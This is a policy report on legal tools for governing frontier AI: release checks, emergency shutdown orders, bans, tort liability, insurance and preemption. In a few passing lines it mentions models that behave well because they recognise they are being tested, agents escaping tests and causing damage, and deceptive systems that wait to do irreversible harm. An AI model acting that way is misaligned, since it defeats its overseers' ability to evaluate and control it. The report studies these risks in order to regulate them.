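Drug trials give a usable estimate of risk because they repeat the same test on many people. If a side effect affects each patient independently with probability p, the chance that none of the n patients in a trial has it is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if none of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure, the FDA can be fairly confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000.

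Nuclear engineers cannot cause thousands of meltdowns to measure the risk, but they can estimate it from how often parts such as pumps and valves fail. If a pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts and its backup fails independently at the same rate, both will fail together once in a million attempts. This estimate holds only if the failures are independent, and a single event can cause several failures at once. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami disabled most of the plant's emergency generators.

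Neither method transfers well to AI. A thousand tests of one model are not independent in the way that a thousand patients are, because the model may behave well in all of them for the same reason, such as recognising that it is being tested. No one has failure rates for the parts of a neural network. In a markup of OpenAI's plan for federal AI law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology writes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. Even tests for cyber and biological dangers lack agreed methods.

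An AI regulator would struggle most to decide whether a model is safe enough. Much of the rest of a licensing system does not depend on measuring a model's safety. A law can prohibit training or release without permission, give officials access to the model, and make permission conditional on monitoring and a working way to halt the system. A legislature could license developers now on the basis of their precautions, much as European authorities do with high-risk biology laboratories, and add approval of individual models when safety tests improve. However, customers might treat a licence for good precautions as proof that a model is safe.

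### Government checks before release

China has the clearest example of a compulsory check before release. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, officials review the filing before launch and can refuse it. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process.

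China's technical standard requires providers to test a model on at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from a test bank, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and at most 5% of a set it should answer. But the standard mainly concerns the content of answers, including political content that the government forbids. The measures also exempt research and internal use, so a developer could run an experimental agent like OpenAI's without filing anything.

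In the United States, government review of AI models before release is voluntary. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Bullock writes that it called for a programme, led by the National Security Agency, to evaluate models' offensive cyber abilities before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that companies may give the government access up to 30 days before release, and that the order says it does not require a licence. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

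OpenAI's plan of 2 June 2026 would require testing by CAISI, the federal body that evaluates AI models, but would let a developer release a model if CAISI missed a deadline. Khan writes that CAISI could not block the model even if it finished testing in time.

American drug law once had a similar deadline. Under a 1938 act, a new drug application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. When a company applied in 1960 to sell the sedative thalidomide, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the end of 1961, doctors in Europe had linked the drug to severe birth defects. The company withdrew its application in March 1962, and Congress abolished automatic approval that year. OpenAI's proposal would give CAISI less power than the FDA had under the 1938 act, which let the FDA refuse applications.

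Anthropic published a rival plan eight days after OpenAI's. Khan compares Anthropic's plan to the way the FAA certifies aircraft, because the government could block a model that failed its tests or reverse a release.

The EU does not require approval before release, but a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission's main power applies later, under Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets it require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and the Commission can make the company's promises binding. The demand is formally a request, but the Commission can fine a company that refuses. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, though a challenge does not automatically suspend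 it.

Withdrawing a model works if it runs on its developer's computers, but achieves little once the developer has published its weights, because thousands of people may already have copies.

| Gate | When it applies | Can officials block the model? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing rules | Before public launch | Yes | In force since August 2023 |
| US voluntary framework | Up to 30 days before release | Not under the framework itself | Ordered in June 2026 |
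| OpenAI's proposal | Before release | No | Not law |
| Anthropic's proposal | Before and after release | Yes | Not law |
| EU AI Act | Mainly after release | Yes, in the EU | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| AB 1 (California) | In an emergency, including during training | Yes | Introduced 7 December 2026 |

### The Fable 5 case

Within days of the June order, the American government showed that it could also force a company to stop offering a model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department prohibited Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. Bullock explains that in practice this meant withdrawing the model from the public entirely. A public service cannot easily check every user's nationality. According to Lawfare, Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models, and access returned on 1 July.

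The department relied on its power to control exports, which rests mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so an export order can affect foreign users in California. It is less clear that using a model over the internet counts as receiving the technology, because the department's earlier guidance on cloud computing suggested that running software remotely generally doesn't count as exporting it.

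Bullock calls the powers "potentially legally questionable" and says Anthropic received no due process. The 2018 act helps explain the lack of process, because it exempts export decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally requires federal agencies to explain their decisions and lets companies challenge them in court. Bullock criticises the government for apparently being caught by surprise and having to improvise, but takes no side on whether the order was wise, which depends on how serious the vulnerability behind it was.

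Bullock and Lawfare both describe the result as licensing in practice. The June order says that no licence is required, but developers now know that the Commerce Department can shut down a release it objects to, so they have a strong reason to seek approval first. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The argument is persuasive, although a true licensing law would also specify what evidence a company must submit and how it could appeal.

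### Emergency orders under AB 1

The phrase "kill switch", as in LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), can refer to a developer's technical ability to shut down a model, which SB 1047 would have required, or to an official's legal power to order a shutdown, which AB 1 would create.

Under AB 1, California's Office of Emergency Services could issue an order to contain a critical safety incident or to disclose information about one, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that officials could use this power to halt a model's training. The bill would also widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include the losses of control of summer 2026, so an order could follow an escape that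 injured nobody. Developers would have to report incidents within one hour if lives were at imminent risk, which would let the office act the same day.

Bauer-Kahan's summary of the bill does not specify how much evidence the office would need, how long an order could last or how a developer could appeal, and these details determine how strong the power is. SB 27, by contrast, requires the same office to make formal findings before it imposes new limits. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, published two weeks before AB 1, argues that a shutdown law needs a defined trigger, a named decision-maker and a tested procedure.

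Aviation law offers a model for appeals against emergency stop orders. In an emergency, the US Federal Aviation Administration can ground an airline immediately by suspending its certificate. The airline then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there is an emergency. The board must rule on that question within five days and decide the full appeal within 60.

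How long an order lasts also determines who carries the burden of proof. If a developer had to stay shut down until it satisfied the office, the burden would fall on the developer, as it does with a licence. If the order expired after 14 days unless a judge extended it, the state would have to show that the danger continued. A legislature could reasonably accept weaker evidence for pausing a training run than for switching off a model on sale. A developer can usually resume training from a saved copy and loses mainly time, while hospitals and other customers may depend on a model that is on sale.

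### Bans and moratoria

Some legislators want to ban the most dangerous systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

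California's SB 11, introduced on 7 December 2026, is probably the bill behind the temporary moratorium on self-improving AI that KTVU reported. The legislature has not yet considered it.

A ban spares officials from judging each model, but its effect then depends on how it defines what is prohibited. As its title indicates, the Reason article objects that the federal bill would cover AI systems people already use. A narrower definition would let developers work right up to the legal limit without knowing exactly where the danger begins. A biologist can establish whether a bacterium consists of mirror-image molecules, so a ban on making one would be fairly clear. Recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree, because developers already use models to write code and run experiments, and there is no agreed way to measure it. To be enforceable in court, a moratorium would have to list prohibited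 activities, such as letting AI agents design training runs without human approval.

### The case for licensing frontier models

Some harms can't be undone, and a penalty afterwards does little for the victims. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic, Elixir Sulfanilamide, without testing whether the solvent was poisonous. It killed more than 100 people. Selling an untested drug was legal, and the FDA could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that they contained alcohol. The company paid a fine of $26,100. Congress then passed the 1938 act.

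A frontier model could do serious damage, and a developer that published its weights could never take them back. Some developers accept the need for binding limits. According to Newsweek, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wrote in December 2026 that governments will need to "define the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027.

Suppose a review delays a model by two months and each month's delay costs society $2 billion. If the review would catch half of all dangerous models, and a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the review is worth the delay when the chance of disaster without it exceeds 0.8%, because 0.8% × 50% × $1 trillion is $4 billion. Nobody knows the real figures, but the calculation shows why people who agree on what delay costs can still disagree about licensing if they disagree about the danger.

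### The case against

People can die waiting for a useful product to be approved. In a 2008 paper, the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access to new drugs under a 1992 law that sped up FDA reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that later proved unsafe. But deadlines also put pressure on reviewers. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found the same year that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed this result.

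AI products change faster than medicines. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so a developer would often have replaced a model by the end of a ten-month review. Delay also reduces safety if the new model is more secure than the old one. A workable AI licence would need a review that took weeks, so the regulator would need far more staff per application than the FDA has.

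Licensing can protect companies that already have licences from new competitors. Khan compares compulsory audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier. The effect depends on the threshold at which the requirements apply and on who pays. The FDA's fee for a new drug application with clinical data is over $4 million, but a small company can have it waived for its first application. A regulator that keeps revising its standards is also open to influence from the developers with the most expertise.

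Mowshowitz responds to the charge of favouritism by arguing that the restrictions in AB 1 and SB 27 fall only on frontier laboratories, so they would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This is a good argument for small companies that build ordinary AI products, but it is less convincing for a company about to become the next frontier laboratory, which would face the full cost of compliance before it had many customers.

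Politicians can also misuse the power to refuse approval. In 2011 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the FDA's plan to let girls under 17 buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. A federal judge ruled in 2013 that her decision was "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent". The judge could compare her decision with the written reasoning of the FDA's scientists.

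When the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5, much of the online commentary was speculation about the administration's motives. Published criteria, written reasons and a fast appeal would make a politically motivated decision easier to expose, though they would not prevent one. Rejecting a licensing law because of that risk would leave in place the power the department used in June 2026, without those protections.

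## Compensation claims, strict liability and compulsory insurance

Fines, licences and stop orders depend on officials willing to act, but someone injured by a product can sue for compensation without waiting for them. The money goes to the victim, unlike the penalties that attorneys general collect. In the United States, these claims come under tort law, which judges have mostly developed case by case.

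### What a claimant must prove

In a negligence case, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. Since a 1947 case about a runaway barge, American judges have sometimes tested care with the formula B < P × L. Under this test, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose cost (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Suppose that $2 million of monitoring would cut the chance of a $100 million break-in from 5% to 1%. Monitoring would reduce the expected loss by $4 million, which is more than it costs, so skipping it would be negligent.

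In product liability, the claimant must prove that a defect in a product's manufacture, design or warnings caused the injury. Disputes over AI are most likely to concern design. Many US states require the claimant to describe a reasonable, safer alternative design. California is more favourable to claimants, because once the claimant proves that the design caused the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

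Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities requires neither carelessness nor a defect. A company that blasts rock with dynamite pays for the damage however careful it was. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that many judges follow, the activity must pose a highly significant and foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Few companies train frontier models, so a judge could find that training is not in common use. The judge would have more trouble deciding whether it is risky enough, because experts disagree about how dangerous the models are.

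Suppose an agent escapes from a test despite the best available monitoring and damages a hospital's equipment. The hospital probably has no claim in negligence or product liability, because the developer was not negligent and never sold the agent, but under strict liability the developer would have to pay for the damage.

The law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), objects that strict liability would discourage AI systems whose benefits are large but hard for a court to see. The objection is partly right, because a developer could have to pay for all the harm while collecting only some of the benefits. If a model brings society $10 billion in benefits and $3 billion in expected harm, releasing it is worthwhile, but a developer that collects only $2 billion of those benefits would keep it off the market.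 Negligence has the opposite fault, because a careful developer pays nothing for harm that its precautions don't prevent and so has no reason to do less of the dangerous activity.

### Where AI makes proof hard

Causation is difficult to prove when a model is one of several contributors to a disaster. Suppose a terrorist has a 5% chance of making a working weapon without a model's help and an 8% chance with it. The model accounts for three in every eight successful attacks, or 37.5%. A civil court normally asks whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm, and 37.5% is below half, so every victim would lose. Strict liability does not solve this problem, because the claimant must still prove causation.

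A company can also avoid liability when someone else's crime caused the harm. A woman sued OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. But courts do hold companies responsible for misuse they should have foreseen, so these cases usually depend on what the company knew.

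A specific warning makes it much harder for a company to plead ignorance. In April 2026 a woman asked a San Francisco court for protection from a former boyfriend who she said used ChatGPT to plan threats against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued, after learning of the situation. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge ordered the company to keep the account locked until a further hearing in May and to give her lawyers his chat logs. If OpenAI had restored the account and the man had then attacked her, the company could hardly have argued that the attack was unforeseeable.

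Developers are also losing the argument that nobody could foresee an escape. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs allege that after the Hugging Face attack, reports emerged of companies investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. But to prove negligence, a claimant must also name a precaution that the developer should have taken. If nobody knows how to make an agent reliably obedient, a court may find that the developer did all it reasonably could. Not training the model would have prevented the escape, but courts seldom treat carrying on a lawful business as negligent.

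Much of the damage from AI may also be purely financial, and courts are reluctant to award compensation for lost income alone. In 2019 California's highest court refused to let local businesses recover such losses in negligence after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles drove their customers away. Businesses that lost a week's trade because an AI agent disabled a shared payment system could be refused compensation on the same grounds.

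### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The first important American ruling on chatbots as products came in a case about Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google that October. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) summarises her complaint, which alleges that he became addicted to chatbots imitating characters from *Game of Thrones* and that many of the app's chatbots insisted they were real people.

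The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred all the claims, and that the app was not a product. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, Character Technologies argued that product liability covers tangible goods, not software. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

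Conway held that the app was a product where the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). A missing age check is clearly a defect in the app, while a character's political opinion is an idea or expression within it. A chatbot's claims to be human are harder to classify, because the company designs its chatbots to produce words.

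The judge also let a claim against Google proceed, although Google had not released the app. Google employees raised concerns in 2021 that people might read too much meaning into such a model's output. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* quotes her conclusion that the allegations could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective. The post adds that she could not yet consider any later steps by Google to correct the problem. Companies may conclude from this that writing down safety concerns is risky.

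No jury heard the case. Character.AI and Google agreed "in principle" to settle it, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. According to JURIST, they also agreed to settle suits from Colorado, New York and Texas. JURIST reported that the court dismissed Garcia's suit in January 2026 and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. Conway's ruling is therefore one trial judge's view of facts she had to assume were true. Other courts may follow it but don't have to.

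### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes's summary of the complaint. He died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) recounts their allegations that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and offered to help draft a note. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing his death, saying that he had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

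That defence raises the hardest form of the problem of intervening misuse. Courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, for which nobody else was liable. The Raines reply that a company offering a chatbot to teenagers can foresee that some will be in distress, and should therefore design the product with them in mind.

The case is still pending. On 3 February 2026 the court joined it with others, twelve in all according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) also put challenges to the complaints on hold. One San Francisco court now handles the shared questions before trial, chiefly whether the model GPT-4o was defective, as the Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* explains. In October, lawyers filed four more suits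 that they expected to be added to the group, according to Bernard and Hendrix.

A related pair of cases could matter more for bystanders. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and both their estates have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions. Courthouse News reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the suit from Soelberg's estate while the state case continued. That ruling concerned overlapping lawsuits and did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective. Adams was not the user in those conversations, and most victims of an AI disaster would be in her position.

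### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European legislators have settled by statute whether software is a product, a question Conway had to answer from old cases. Under Directive 2024/2853, software, including AI systems, is a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. The maker is liable for a defect without proof of carelessness, and its total liability is not capped.

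The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Products already on sale stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial modification, including one made through a software update, can bring an older product under the new ones. Germany's cabinet approved a bill to implement the directive in December 2025, which then needed parliament's approval. A directive does not by itself give one private party rights against another, so in a state that misses the deadline, an injured person must rely on the old national law, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

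The most useful provisions for AI claims concern evidence. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

A court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must also presume causation. If technical complexity would make a defect, causation or both excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume whatever the claimant shows is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

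Suppose an AI health assistant advises a patient to double the dose of a medicine, and the patient's kidneys fail. The patient, and perhaps the developer, cannot explain why the model gave that advice. Under the directive, the patient can show the conversation and a doctor's opinion and ask for the developer's test records. If the developer withholds records that the court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the developer must prove otherwise.

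The company can still escape liability, for example by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence under certain conditions. The defence could be valuable to AI developers, since researchers often discover a model's dangerous behaviour long after its release. But a company cannot avoid liability merely because a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage.

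The directive would have done little for Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim under it, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of non-professional data. Also, OpenAI had not put its experimental agents on the market.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue over an AI company's fault rather than a defect in its product. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022. The proposal had its own rules on disclosure and a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The 27 member states therefore still apply their own laws to claims based on fault.

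### Harms too large to compensate

A company cannot pay more in compensation than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so the expected cost to its owners is only $500 million. They have no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the danger, although society would gain from spending up to 200 times as much. Economists call a defendant in this position judgment-proof. A company can deliberately become judgment-proof by moving its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets.

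A disaster that destroyed the courts or killed most people would leave no one to sue or to pay damages, so the threat of such a lawsuit has no effect on developers today. Replacing negligence with strict liability doesn't help much, because it changes who owes damages without providing the money to pay them.

### Gabriel Weil's proposal

In a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed that courts make developers pay for the largest risks when deciding cases about smaller accidents. If an AI system caused limited harm in an accident that could have become a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer had taken.

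Let D be a harm that the company can pay for and q its probability, and let U be an uncompensable harm that the same conduct risks with probability r. The expected harm is qD + rU. The company pays only if the smaller harm happens, so a payment X makes it bear the full expected cost if qX = qD + rU. Dividing by q gives:

X = D + (r/q)U

Suppose an AI agent causes $100 million in damage, and the developer's conduct carried a 1% risk of an accident like this one and a 0.001% risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The ratio of the second risk to the first, r/q, is 0.001, so the developer should pay $100 million plus 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10.1 billion. Before the accident, its expected payment was 1% of that, or $101 million, which equals the expected harm from the smaller accident ($1 million) plus the expected harm from the catastrophe ($100 million).

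The sum is for the whole accident, so if 1,000 people each lost $100,000, the court would have to divide the punitive part among them. Otherwise, the developer would pay it 1,000 times.

Nobody knows r. If it were 0.0001%, the developer should pay $1.1 billion, and if it were 0.01%, $100.1 billion. A jury would have to choose between experts whose estimates differ by a factor of 100. Weil replies that leaving the risk out amounts to setting r at zero, which is also an estimate and probably a worse one. This is a good argument against ignoring the risk, but it does not make awards predictable. A legislature could make them more predictable by having an expert agency publish a range for r for each kind of accident.

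American law also limits punitive damages. In California a claimant must normally prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, while Weil's formula would apply even to a developer that meant no harm. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of actual damages would be constitutional. The multiple in the example is 100, and a limit of nine would cut the total from $10.1 billion to $1 billion.

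Weil can cite a 1993 case in which the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But that potential harm came from a fraudulent claim to oil and gas rights, which a judge could value more easily than the end of civilisation. In 2007 the court also barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. Weil's proposal would therefore probably need a statute, which could remove the malice requirement and give developers clear notice of the formula. The constitutional limit would still apply, though a legislature might persuade the courts to treat the extra payment as a charge for risk rather than a punishment.

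The formula also depends on smaller accidents that arise from the same conduct as the catastrophe. A chatbot's bad medical advice is weak evidence of the danger of an engineered pandemic, so r would be close to zero. A deceptive system that behaved well until it could do irreversible damage would cause no smaller accident first. A developer that cannot pay $10.1 billion is still judgment-proof, so Weil would also require developers to carry insurance.

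### How the nuclear industry insures its reactors

In the 1950s American companies would not build nuclear plants without protection from ruinous lawsuits, and insurers would not offer enough cover. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which makes insurance compulsory and spreads the largest losses across the industry. In 2024 Congress extended the act to the end of 2065.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
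|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | The insurers of the plant where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Industry pool | Operators of all large reactors, up to about $166 million per reactor | About $15.6 billion with 94 reactors |
| Above the cap | Nobody automatically; Congress must decide what to do | No fixed sum |

Operators pay into the pool only after an accident whose damages exceed the first layer of cover. They pay in instalments of at most about $25 million per reactor a year, so victims of a major accident could wait more than six years for the full $16.1 billion. After a serious release of radiation, the companies give up most of their usual defences, so claimants do not have to prove negligence. The cover also extends to suppliers, so victims need not work out which company's part failed.

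The act worked well at the scale of Three Mile Island in 1979, when insurers quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million. The act has never had to cover an accident as large as Fukushima, whose costs Japan's government put at 23.4 trillion yen in 2023, or over $150 billion. An American accident of that size would cost almost ten times the cap. Japanese law sets no cap on an operator's liability, but Fukushima's operator could not pay either, and the state took control of it in 2012.

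The liability cap subsidizes operators, because they do not pay to insure losses above it. In return, victims get a fund that remains available even if an operator goes bankrupt. The pool also gives every operator a financial interest in its competitors' safety, and after Three Mile Island the nuclear industry set up its own body to inspect plants and compare their performance.

An AI pool would have fewer members than the nuclear one. To match the nuclear fund's $16 billion, five developers would each have to promise about $3.2 billion, roughly a third of what OpenAI took in during the third quarter of 2026. The leading companies could probably manage that, but one accident might affect several of them at once if their models shared a weakness. Even the full $16 billion would cover only 0.16% of a $10 trillion catastrophe.

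### What insurers exclude, and proposals to make cover compulsory

Insurers have been moving away from AI risk. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Some specialist insurers sell AI cover, but the amounts are small compared with the possible losses. The same newspaper reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though another of its sources put the figure much lower.

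The insurers mainly fear that many customers will claim at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, it can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $100 million, and will almost never face more than 130. If all the businesses instead depend on one AI model that has a 1% chance each year of failing for all of them, the average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the model fails.

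Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether to allow the exclusions, and to require frontier companies that sell to public bodies to carry explicit cover for AI-related risks. That would stop a company from discovering only after an accident that its general policy did not apply. Two of the paper's contributors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the idea.

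In a 2024 paper, Cristian Trout proposed following the nuclear liability system more closely. Developers would be strictly liable, up to a limit, for the most serious AI accidents and would have to insure against them. The European Parliament had asked in 2020 for strict liability and compulsory insurance for high-risk AI, with payments of up to €2 million for a death or injury, but the Commission did not adopt the plan.

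Supporters of compulsory insurance expect insurers to act as private inspectors, charging more to developers that don't monitor their agents. Insurers of steam boilers greatly improved safety in the nineteenth century by inspecting them, but the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers often do little to reduce risk, because they can raise prices instead. AI insurers also lack the accident statistics that insurers normally use to set prices. Compulsory cover could still help with accidents costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which could bankrupt a small developer but which the insurance market could absorb. A government would have to decide who pays for larger losses.

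### Liability shields in return for audits

Some legislators have proposed protecting developers from lawsuits if they accept outside checks. The first version of California's SB 813 would have given a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage if an approved private body had certified its model. The final law does not include this defence. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers whose products assist professionals such as doctors, if they publish technical details about their models. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

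A liability shield could persuade companies to accept audits that the state has no power to impose, and would reward developers for meeting a standard they can read in advance. But if a developer hires a lenient auditor who certifies it despite a fault that a better auditor would have found, a full shield would leave anyone harmed by that fault unable to claim compensation from the developer. The Gujarat trial, in which auditors chosen by factories concealed most of the worst pollution, suggests that this would happen often.

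In American law, regulatory approval blocks some lawsuits over medical products but not others. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that the FDA's full approval of a medical device blocks most state-law claims that its design was unsafe. The next year it let a patient sue over the warning label on an approved drug. Device makers get this protection only after a detailed review by a public agency, and no AI developer undergoes such a review.

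Congress gave vaccine makers strong protection from liability, but combined it with compensation for people injured by vaccines. Since 1988 these people have claimed first from a federal fund, without having to prove that the maker did anything wrong. The fund has paid out about $5 billion and is financed by a tax of 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents. The same arrangement for AI would require developers to pay into a fund before anyone got hurt. It would also require a list of recognised injuries, which is much harder to write for a general-purpose model than for a vaccine.

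Brundage and colleagues propose a far narrower protection, with safe harbours for auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow established practices, "while avoiding a liability gap". An evaluator who breaks a model's safeguards to test them should not have to fear a lawsuit from the developer, and protecting that evaluator does the public little harm.

California's SB 53 neither shields developers from liability nor gives injured people a right to sue under the act. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the bill lost liability provisions after industry lobbying. Ordinary tort law still applies, and a claimant can try to use a developer's failure to follow its own framework as evidence of negligence.

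A legislature could encourage audits by exempting developers from punitive damages if they pass an audit by an assessor the state has chosen. A developer would still owe full compensation, and it would lose the exemption if it had misled the assessor. It would also have to carry insurance for the compensation, so that victims are paid even if the developer cannot pay them itself.

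## Which government may impose the duties

A court can strike down a clear, sensible and well-enforced safety duty if it finds that the wrong government imposed it or that it infringes a constitutional right. In the United States, both risks fall mainly on the states, because they, not Congress, have passed the binding statutes on frontier AI.

Under the doctrine of preemption, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also take a whole subject away from the states. Nuclear power shows how much state law can survive preemption. The federal government alone regulates the radiation safety of reactors, but in 1983 the Supreme Court let California keep a moratorium on new plants because the state had justified it by the economic risk of having nowhere to put the waste. A year later the Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not rule out punitive damages under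 Oklahoma law for the plutonium contamination of a worker, Karen Silkwood.

### What the draft federal act would displace

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would bar states for three years from keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". "Development" means what a developer does with a model before deploying it, including setting training objectives, training, fine-tuning, and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. States would keep their generally applicable laws, common-law remedies, and rules on anything that happens once a model is deployed.

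No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so it is unclear how judges would read it. Bullock expects them to consider a state law's practical effect as well as its wording. He cites a 2012 Supreme Court case about the slaughter of pigs. Federal law barred states from adding their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate, so California instead banned the sale of meat from certain mistreated animals. The Court struck down the ban because, in effect, it regulated how slaughterhouses operated. By the same reasoning, California could not save a duty to test models during training from preemption by rewriting it as a ban on selling untested models.

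On that reading, the main Californian measures would probably divide like this:

| Measure | Would probably fall | Would probably or possibly survive |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety frameworks and risk assessments before release | Reports of incidents involving released models |
| AB 1 | Evaluators who oversee training, orders to halt training | Orders to withdraw a released model |
| SB 27 | The cap on computing power for research | Possibly the waiting period before a new model may automate research |
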